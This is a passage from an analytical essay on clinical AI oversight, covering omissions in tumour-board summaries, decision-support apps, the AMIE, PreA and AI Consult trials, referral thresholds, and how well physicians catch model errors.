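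The radiologist confirms that the scans are described correctly, and the pathologist confirms the lymph node findings. The oncologist proposes a standard drug that can be dangerous for people with heart disease, a reasonable choice for the patient described in the summary. The surgeon has met Ruth, but they talked mostly about the operation. Everyone has checked the part they know about and found no mistake.

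If the summary had falsely stated that Ruth's cancer had spread to her lungs, the radiologist would have objected at once because she knew otherwise. An omission doesn't contradict anything the specialists know, so adding more of them helps only if one happens to know the missing fact or thinks to ask. According to the CancerNetwork interview *How is AI advancing tumor boards care coordination and treatment planning*, colleagues at today's meetings are sometimes surprised to learn that a patient had a particular study done. Preparation by hand also leaves things out, so the relevant comparison is how often each method does so and how serious the gaps are.

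Oncotimia can link each completed field to a passage in the records, but these links do not reveal omissions. If the model leaves out a letter, someone has to read the records to find the omission, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

A system can at least show some gaps in the patient's information. The form could have a field for heart disease that distinguishes "none" from "no information found". The software described in *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026) prompts the user for missing details before it proposes a treatment. Either feature might have led Ruth's surgeon to look for the cardiologist's letter or call her family doctor. But a model must detect a gap before it can prompt anyone to fill it, and both models in the Hull study did very poorly at choosing "not enough information" when that was the right answer.

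A hospital could also have staff compare a random sample of summaries with the full records. Suppose a board discusses 40 patients a week and 2% of summaries leave out something important, which would affect about 40 patients a year. If staff checked two summaries a week, they would find one such omission every 25 weeks on average. These checks would eventually show how common omissions are, but they would protect very few of the patients affected.

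### Explanations in the board's own terms

Banerji and colleagues argued in *Nature* in March 2025 that a model's explanations should use concepts the whole clinical team shares, such as a cancer's stage (how far it has spread) and grade (how abnormal its cells look). If a model recommended an operation for Ruth because her cancer had not spread beyond the bowel and nearby lymph nodes, the radiologist and the pathologist could each check part of that reason. A coloured map of the pixels that influenced the model would mean little to most of the board.

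This suits tumour boards because members from different disciplines already use these terms to explain their findings to each other. It would also help them find the source of a disagreement. If the model and the surgeon recommend different treatments because they staged the cancer differently, another scan may settle the matter.

The explanation also has to match how the model reached its answer. A language model can write a convincing paragraph about stage and grade even when its recommendation was based on something else. A developer can prevent this by having one part of the system estimate a fixed list of agreed concepts, such as stage and grade, and a second part recommend a treatment from those estimates alone. But the second part then cannot take account of anything missing from the list. If the list contained only facts about the tumour, Ruth's heart trouble could not affect the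 recommendation, even if her records mentioned it.

### Sorting out the standard cases

EasyOncology, a much simpler program, shows both the benefits and the limits of working from agreed concepts. This German smartphone app uses a decision tree written by oncologists, not a model trained on data. For melanoma, a skin cancer, it asks about factors such as the tumour's thickness, whether the skin over it has broken down and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. It needs only two answers for simple cases.

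German cancer centres have to register many melanoma patients with a tumour board, but discussion is optional for "standard cases" with a clear treatment. In *Digital decision support for structural improvement of melanoma tumor boards*, Hoier, Groß-Ophoff-Müller and colleagues (2024) asked whether a decision-support app could handle these cases when a physician registers the patient. They compared the app's advice with past board decisions in Cologne for 111 of 705 melanoma cases and reported 97% concordance. That figure counts as concordant 21 cases in which the app and the board differed but a specialist considered both options correct, sometimes because treatment had changed since the board met.

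In two of the three remaining cases, a scan had shown something unclear, and the app advised a discussion at the board. Hoier and colleagues counted this advice as an error, although it is what one would want from software that sorts cases. The third patient was 80 years old and had small tumours near the original one. The app recommended surgery to remove them, followed by drug treatment. The board instead chose to inject a virus that attacks cancer cells, because of the patient's age and the difficult location of the tumours, neither of which the app considered.

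The study does not show that the app can recognise standard cases unaided. The researchers had already excluded patients with relapses, brain metastases, other cancers, serious illnesses or missing data. In everyday use, the registering physician would have to exclude such patients, and Hoier and colleagues note that this physician sometimes lacks the experience to recognise a standard case. If the registration left out a serious illness, the app could give advice suited to a patient without that illness, and the board might never discuss the case.

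The time saved may also be modest. At three minutes each, skipping all 111 discussions would have saved about five and a half hours over four years. A busier board, or one with more standard cases, would save more. Much of the preparation would remain, because the pathologist would still have to examine every patient's tissue.

### Expert review on request

A clinician submits an anonymous case to PrecisCa.AI, a second-opinion service, and language models analyse it and return an answer in two or three minutes. The clinician can then ask a human expert to review the answer, but the service does not require this.

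Between 10 December 2025 and 23 January 2026, 89 clinicians from several continents submitted 256 cases. The reported "100% processing success" means that the service returned an answer for every case, correct or not. Users rated 43 of the 256 answers for helpfulness, with an average score of 3.7 out of 5. Experts had not yet finished grading the quality of the answers, and the first results don't include how many clinicians asked for an expert.

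A physician is still in the loop because the clinician who submitted the case decides what to do with the answer. How much protection this gives depends on the clinician's expertise. A breast cancer specialist can probably tell when an answer about breast cancer needs a second look, but physicians with no oncologists to ask, like those at the Mongolian hospital that used Watson, may never press the button for an expert.

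## The model as a junior provider in the referral chain

Derraz and colleagues also suggested placing AI advice low in the referral chain, where patients like Ruth would encounter it long before a tumour board reviewed their cases. Researchers have tested three versions. In one, a model takes the patient's history and drafts a plan for a physician to approve. In another, it talks to patients while they wait for a hospital appointment. In the third, it checks the clinician's work. None of the studies concerned cancer, but one, in Kenya, measured whether patients got better.

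### Taking the history and withholding advice

AMIE, the Google system that an earlier study tried on invented breast cancer cases, normally ends a conversation by telling the patient what might be wrong. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version that leaves this to a physician. It works as follows:

1. The system asks about symptoms, earlier illnesses, drugs and family history. It keeps a running summary, which helps it choose the next question.
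2. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart.
3. It reads its summary back to the patient, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will see the conversation.
4. A separate component screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. This means a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test, drug or referral, tailored to that patient.
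5. Another component writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps.

The physician sees the transcript, the note and the message on one screen and can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or arranging to speak to the patient. They can do this hours later, so nobody has to watch the chat. If Ruth asked whether she had cancer, the system would decline to discuss it, as it did when an actor in the study asked the same question.

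In the study, actors played out 60 invented cases in typed conversations. Each case went to AMIE, a primary care physician with only a few years' experience, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant (a clinician who usually works under a physician's supervision). The clinicians also had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

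| | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Details invented or misremembered | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

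AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms the case writers had listed, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians.

The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had to type, keep quiet about their conclusions and follow rules they had never practised. Doctors learn to think about the diagnosis while they take a history and usually tell the patient what they think. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, caution against treating the results as a measure of how well these professions do their normal jobs. The diagnosis scores also come from an AI program that compared each answer with the case writer's.

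The study is more convincing as evidence that the arrangement can work at all. The screening mostly worked, and none of AMIE's conversations definitely contained individual advice, although one in ten may have. But what counts as advice is partly a matter of opinion. Three people who labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of them.

### What the supervising physicians changed

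The supervising physicians often edited the notes, but their edits did little to improve diagnostic quality. Independent raters judged that editing improved the diagnostic quality of AMIE's notes in about four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. When the same supervisors edited the human clinicians' notes, they improved about 12 of those written by physicians and ten of those written by the other group.

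Part of the difference may be statistical, because AMIE's notes started out better and so had more room to get worse. The supervisors and the raters may also have wanted different things. Supervisors often deleted AMIE's explanation of its diagnosis to shorten the note, and a rater might have preferred to keep it. Some useful edits would barely affect a quality score. For example, the supervisors consistently removed invented symptoms.

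In one note, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then reasoned that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely because the patient had no such pain. A supervisor who read only the note would have found the reasoning sound. The transcript was on the screen beside the note, but reading it takes time.

Supervising physicians took about 60% as long to review an AMIE case as physicians in an earlier study had taken to hold a whole typed consultation. At that rate, a physician could review 50 cases in the time needed for 30 such consultations. The saving is modest, and it might be smaller compared with spoken consultations, since most people talk faster than they type. The supervisors also took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. They described the work as demanding.

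They could also only approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Several wanted to ask the patient a quick question but couldn't. Ruth's own doctor would hardly need to ask about her heart trouble, but a supervisor who had never met her would have only what she typed.

### AMIE with patients in Boston

Real patients used AMIE between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment, after clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. The study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints.

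This version showed patients a list of possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, to discuss with their clinician. Patients saw the list before anyone had approved it, so the physician was, strictly speaking, on the loop rather than in it during the chat. A patient who found the list reassuring could have cancelled the appointment. Two patients missed their appointments without coming to harm, one because her symptoms had gone and the other because she was out of state on the day of a video visit.

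To guard against such problems, a supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the advice looked dangerous. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as upcoming. They also talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes.

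The absence of stops in 100 chats is only partly reassuring, because a run of 100 without one would still happen about one time in 20 if the true rate were 3%. The study also tests AMIE's safety under conditions that nobody would keep up, since having a physician watch every chat would take more physician time than a practice uses now.

For 98 patients, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the researchers relied on the conclusion of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list first.

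Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. No patient or treating clinician saw AMIE's plans. Juniors who order too many tests are a familiar problem, and in a referral chain the burden falls on the specialists.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so this may be easy to fix. When clinicians had read the output, they found it helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. Some compared it to the work of a third-year medical student. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off.

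### Chatbots before the hospital consultation

Two large Chinese trials did have comparison groups. The model had a more limited role in the earlier one, reported in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan et al., 2024). In that trial, a chatbot helped reception nurses with questions such as which department to go to. According to Yale Scientific, the trial took place in Wuhan, and the chatbot was trained on 35,000 real conversations between patients and reception nurses.

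*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, describes a system in which patients mostly spoke to a chatbot and a nurse stepped in when the system detected low confidence in an answer. Among 2,164 patients, average satisfaction was 3.91 with the chatbot and nurses together and 3.39 with nurses alone. Patients had to repeat themselves in 3.2% of cases with the combined system, compared with 14.4% with nurses alone.

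The review criticises the researchers for apparently treating every patient as independent, although only 20 nurses took part, switching between the two arrangements every four hours. A single nurse's bad temper could therefore have affected dozens of ratings.

For a referral chain, it matters more how well the chatbot flagged its uncertain answers. Of the 40 answers the researchers later identified as doubtful or potentially harmful, the system had flagged 34 for a nurse and let six through. At a reception desk, a bad answer may send someone to the wrong floor, but the same miss rate would be much more worrying if the question were whether Ruth needed a colonoscopy.

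In the other trial, the chatbot's task was closer to medical work. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without first seeing a family doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a chatbot built to do part of the family doctor's job. It asked about the patient's complaint for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a referral report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

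The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients used PreA alone, used it with a staff member's help, or did not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients used it alone and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Staff help made no noticeable difference.

The consultation times don't include the time specialists spent reading the report. They took about 15 seconds, compared with four seconds for the control group's report, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. A specialist who sees 28 patients in a shift would save about half an hour if every patient used PreA.

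Specialists rated the reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 in the control group. But the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any extra information would have seemed helpful by comparison. The trial did not test a paper questionnaire, which might have achieved some of the same benefit.

Tao and colleagues also found PreA's reports better than the specialists' own notes. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison included cases in which the specialist had written nothing and left out cases in which the specialist and PreA disagreed. The specialists had also read PreA's report before writing their notes, so agreement between the notes and reports is hard to interpret.

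The trial measured time and satisfaction, but not health outcomes. Specialists ordered about as many tests and treatments with PreA as without it, and a computer program could not tell the two sets of notes apart. The researchers take this as a sign that specialists kept thinking for themselves, but it could also mean that PreA's reports saved time without affecting decisions. Shorter consultations are an improvement only if patients don't lose the chance to mention something important.

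Every patient in the PreA trial was already about to see a specialist, so PreA did not have to decide who needed one. It did the family doctor's paperwork, but it could not make the family doctor's most dangerous mistake, which is sending home a patient who needs a specialist.

### Checking the clinician's work in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a model in the opposite order. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no senior colleague to ask. The officer examines the patient and types notes, and a program called AI Consult reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means it has found a critical problem. The officer can follow the advice or ignore it.

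According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first tried a system that reminded clinicians of the steps for common conditions, but it could not handle the variety of patients. A first version based on a language model led to some improvements, but Penda still needed a design that intervened at the right moments without producing so many alerts that clinicians stopped reading them.

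The 2025 study covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult kept more complete records, followed clinical standards more closely and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, according to the summary in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Fewer errors should improve patients' health, but not in every case, because many people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does.

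Agweyu and colleagues then tested for that link in a randomised trial. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, or death.

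Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the trial did not show a benefit because the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw figures slightly favour the control group and the adjusted ones favour AI Consult, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and only 401 to the control group. If treatment failed more often there for reasons unrelated to the software, the raw figures would make the software look worse than it was.

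The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

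But experts who read 2,000 records thought that officers with AI Consult more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. Consultations took about 11 minutes in both groups.

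The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was not justified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 232 cases where officers ignored the advice, at least 484 involved officers who followed some or all of it, so partly following good advice seems to have been a more common problem than ignoring it.

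This review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often AI Consult gave a green signal to a bad decision, the error that would matter for Ruth. The program also reads only what the officer types. If the officer never asks about bowel habits, the notes describe a tired woman, and a green signal may be reasonable given those notes.

The trial provides little evidence about cancer because only 1.5% of the patients were over 55 and most had infections. Two weeks of follow-up is also too short to reveal a missed cancer. If an officer sent a patient like Ruth home with iron tablets, and she was still waiting for them to work at the follow-up call, the researchers would count her treatment as a success.

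### How the model differs from a human junior

Morrell and colleagues compared medical AI to a nurse practitioner. A human junior's limits come from a licence, an employer and a supervisor, and can be loosened as the junior improves, but a model's limits come from whoever writes its instructions. At Penda, a written prompt defined what counted as critical, and somebody could change that definition for every clinic at once.

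Setting limits in advance does not always keep out patients who fall outside them. The Boston study excluded pregnancy and mental health, but two people with such concerns still started chats because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to talk about. A medical student in that position would probably go and find someone, but a model needs a rule that someone has thought of beforehand.

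A junior also stays the same person from week to week, while an AI system's underlying model can be replaced. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality and may well have been right. But a supervisor who had learned how the first model tended to behave would have had to start again with the second, and might not have noticed the change.

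Training on real consultations can make a model worse. Tao and colleagues trained a copy of PreA further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. Afterwards it failed to offer a diagnosis in 30% of simulated cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%. It had picked up the shortcuts and unfriendly tone of overworked clinicians, as human juniors can.

Junior providers ask for help partly because a rule requires it and partly because they feel something is wrong. The version of AMIE that withholds advice needs neither trigger, since every case goes to a physician. The Wuhan chatbot had to detect its own uncertainty. Vedadi and colleagues describe a chatbot for community health workers in India that passes questions it cannot answer to several nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

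AI Consult sends its alerts back to the officer who made the decision, not up the referral chain. In a clinic with no senior colleague, the model fills a senior's role, though its price is closer to a junior's. The officer has to decide whether to trust it.

Some evidence suggests that models are poor at recognising cases beyond their ability. In Boston, AMIE's confidence in its diagnosis rose over each conversation by a similar amount whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so a supervisor could not have used that confidence to pick out the cases that needed a closer look. Clinicians' confidence was also an unreliable guide in the study with actors, where the physicians were more confident in their assessments and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose work the raters judged at least as complete.

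These studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may judge their own limits better, but testing this would require repeating the trials.

The clearest difference between the model and a junior provider is responsibility. A nurse practitioner knows that they can lose their licence for missing a cancer. With AMIE, the supervising physician takes responsibility for a conversation they did not conduct or hear. Vedadi and colleagues also describe a French service in which a general practitioner rates every chatbot reply within 15 minutes. This gives the physician a better chance to catch a mistake, but it uses physician time that the chatbot was supposed to save.

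### Where to set the threshold

As long as a physician reviews every case, the model doesn't have to identify who is at risk. But reviewing 1,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of physician time. Eventually, a health service will want to use the model to select the patients who need a specialist, and someone will then have to choose the level of estimated risk that warrants a referral.

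Suppose 1,000 patients with tiredness or bowel complaints talk to a model, and 20 of them have cancer. The model gives each patient a risk score and refers everyone above a threshold. The specialist clinic has 200 appointments over the next ten weeks. All the numbers in the table are invented. The last column assumes that the clinic sees patients in the order they arrive.

| Threshold | Patients referred | Cancers referred | Cancers sent home | Extra referrals for each extra cancer | Cancers seen within ten weeks |
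|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 61 | 12 | 8 | | 12 |
| High | 163 | 16 | 4 | 26 | 16 |
| Low | 312 | 18 | 2 | 75 | 12 |
| Very low | 509 | 19 | 1 | 197 | 7 |
| None (refer everyone) | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 491 | 4 |

Each step down the table finds more cancers but takes more referrals for each additional one. Moving from the very high threshold to the high one takes 102 more referrals and finds four more cancers, or about 26 referrals for each. Finding the last cancer takes another 491 referrals. Most of the additional people referred would have an unnecessary examination, which is unpleasant and carries a small risk.

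A hospital that worried only about missed cancers would choose a low threshold, but with 200 appointments, the clinic would then see fewer patients with cancer. The model would refer 312 patients, including 18 with cancer, and the clinic would have time for fewer than two-thirds of those referred. About 12 patients with cancer would be seen in ten weeks, compared with 16 at the high threshold. The other six of the 18 would be on the waiting list, which is better than being sent home.

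The clinic could avoid most of this by seeing the patients with the highest scores first. In ten weeks it would then see at least 16 of the people with cancer, at any of the lower thresholds. A model that ranks patients is more useful to a crowded clinic than one that only answers yes or no, if its scores are reliable. But if Ruth's score is low because she played down her symptoms, ranking puts her at the back of a long queue.

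The right threshold also depends on what happens to the people below it. At the high threshold, the model sends 837 people home, four of them with cancer. If a physician reviewed a random tenth of these cases, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the sample contained none of the four, and the physician might conclude that the model was missing no cancers. Telling patients to come back if they don't improve in a month would probably do more good and costs almost nothing, but it works only if they return.

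A second check aimed at these 837 could do better than a lower threshold. Suppose family doctors made the same decisions without a model, and a program like AI Consult then read their notes. If it flagged two of the four missed cancers and 5% of the other patients, the doctors would get 44 alerts. Acting on all of them would find two more cancers with 44 extra referrals, compared with the 149 it took to find two more by lowering the threshold. If the doctors ignored 23% of the alerts, as the officers in Nairobi did, they would find one or two more cancers.

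If the program missed the same four patients as the doctors, none of the 42 remaining alerts would identify a patient, and the doctors would learn to ignore the next alert.

A health service would need real figures to fill in such a table. A Rwandan study protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, describes one way to get some of them. The study would compare the referral decisions of community health workers and a model with those of a panel of physicians, then check on the patients after five or 14 days. That may be long enough for fevers and infections, but bowel cancer would require many months of follow-up for patients who were sent home, because until then a missed cancer and a correct reassurance look the same.

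## Whether physicians catch the model's errors

A physician in the loop protects patients only by rejecting bad advice and keeping good advice. Researchers measure how well physicians do this by giving them advice whose quality is already known. The researchers have to count the good advice that physicians reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose that a model is right in 90% of cases. A physician reviews every answer, corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the right ones. The share of correct final decisions is then:

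accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × d

If the model is right in 90% of cases, a physician who corrects half of its errors (d = 0.5) raises accuracy by five percentage points. But because correct answers are so much more common than errors, overriding just 5.6% of them (0.05 / 0.9) cancels that gain. Above that rate, patients would do better on average if nobody reviewed the advice.

The table shows how the limit changes with the model's accuracy. The last column is for a physician who corrects half of the model's errors and overrides 5% of its right answers.

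| Model right | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Review helps only if *f* is below | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 21.4% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% | 94.6% |

The physician is equally careful in every row, but stops being useful somewhere between the third and fourth rows. When the model is right 99% of the time, the same habits lower accuracy by more than four percentage points.

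The formula counts all mistakes equally, so it undervalues physicians' review if they mainly catch the dangerous ones. If each error they correct would have done five times as much harm as each one they introduce, and the model is right in 90% of cases, they could override nearly 28% of its correct answers before review did more harm than good. Few of the experiments weight mistakes by harm.

### Physicians with GPT-4

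*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial run in late 2023 with 50 American physicians. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

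Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its score is mostly of historical interest. The score also came from only three runs on six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, which a hospital could fix by writing the prompt for them, or they may have disbelieved good answers, which would be harder to fix.

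GPT-4 helped somewhat more with treatment decisions. In the same group's next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. For a board that discusses 20 patients an hour, an extra two minutes per patient would add 40 minutes, unless somebody did the reading beforehand.

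In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had the AI give its opinion either before or after the physician. Physicians did better with either order than with conventional resources. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians working with the AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human-AI collaboration in health care. AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed either alone less often than expected.

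Physicians who trust the software too little can fail to benefit from it. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, yet its advice did not improve their average accuracy. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, blamed "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the advice too little weight. This corresponds to a high *f* in the formula.

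### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output that should be rejected, shows up as a low *d*. It is much older than language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One in ten led to unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a recent review, identifies a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

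| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is *d*, and the middle one is 1 − *f*. The suggestions were right in 28 of the last 40 cases, or 70%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a final accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced readers did better than someone who copied every suggestion would have, by about one percentage point.

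No hospital would knowingly buy a system that is wrong in three cases out of ten. Radiologists might learn to distrust such a system after a month of use, but those in the experiment read only 50 mammograms, and the system's early performance was misleadingly good. Still, the result fits what happened with Watson, where physicians new to breast cancer moved closer to the software's options than specialists did.

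Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which asked experts to judge whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. But 38 of those changes were from right to wrong, and 29 were from wrong to right. The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate must be higher among cases in which it was wrong.

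Time pressure did not make the experts accept the model's errors more often, but when they did accept them, their estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure. This is only slightly reassuring for a board with three minutes per patient.

Language models add fluent explanations, which may make an error harder to spot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify*, planned a trial to test this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included judging its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

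*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed advice was wrong in three of the six cases. If it did not lower scores in the other three, it lowered them by about 28 points in the cases where it was wrong.

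The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. The effect may have been large, but the course clearly did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias depends on the task, the display and who is accountable for the result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This is a problem in cancer care, where fully checking a model's treatment advice can take more than an hour, as it did in the Brazilian study.

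### 736 decisions about skin disease

Trials with planted errors can exaggerate the problem if they make half of the model's answers wrong, because real models are wrong less often. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the model's own mistakes instead. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw the answer given by CORA, a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

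The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered the questions with the CORA software. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse. This is fairly good evidence that CORA helped them, but nobody reconsidered the questions without it, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

The paper's counts also make it possible to fill in the formula:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
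|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases it got wrong, so *d* was about 34%. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 it got right, so *f* was about 10%. The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but not as well as CORA alone would have done. With this *d*, review would have improved on CORA alone only if *f* had been below 4.8%.

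Most of the loss came from physicians who started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's correct one, which happened in 61 of the 67 cases. This does not feel like overriding the model, but the patient still gets the wrong treatment.

The physicians knew enough to have done much better, but they lacked a way to tell whether their own answer or CORA's was right. In 48 of CORA's 92 errors, they had the right answer before they saw its advice. If they had always chosen correctly between the two answers, they would have been right in 692 cases, or 94%.

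Citations were supposed to help physicians judge CORA's answers, but they helped only when CORA was right. Physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted CORA's correct one 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, 23 of 25 kept their answer if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but only eight of 23 did if one seemed to. A passage about the right disease and drug can seem to support an answer even when it contains no evidence for it.

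These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the physicians may have found support mainly for the more plausible errors. On the other hand, the physicians had to judge every citation before they could continue, and few will read citations that carefully on a working day.

Llama-4 Scout is also far from the best model available. CORA running on GPT-5 reached 93% accuracy on a larger set of the same kind of question. If the physicians still caught 34% of the errors, they would do worse than CORA alone if they missed or rejected more than about 2.5% of its right answers.

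### When the model is better than the reviewer

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. One used the records of 76 randomly chosen emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, and two other physicians scored the suggestions without knowing their source.

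| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician had seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

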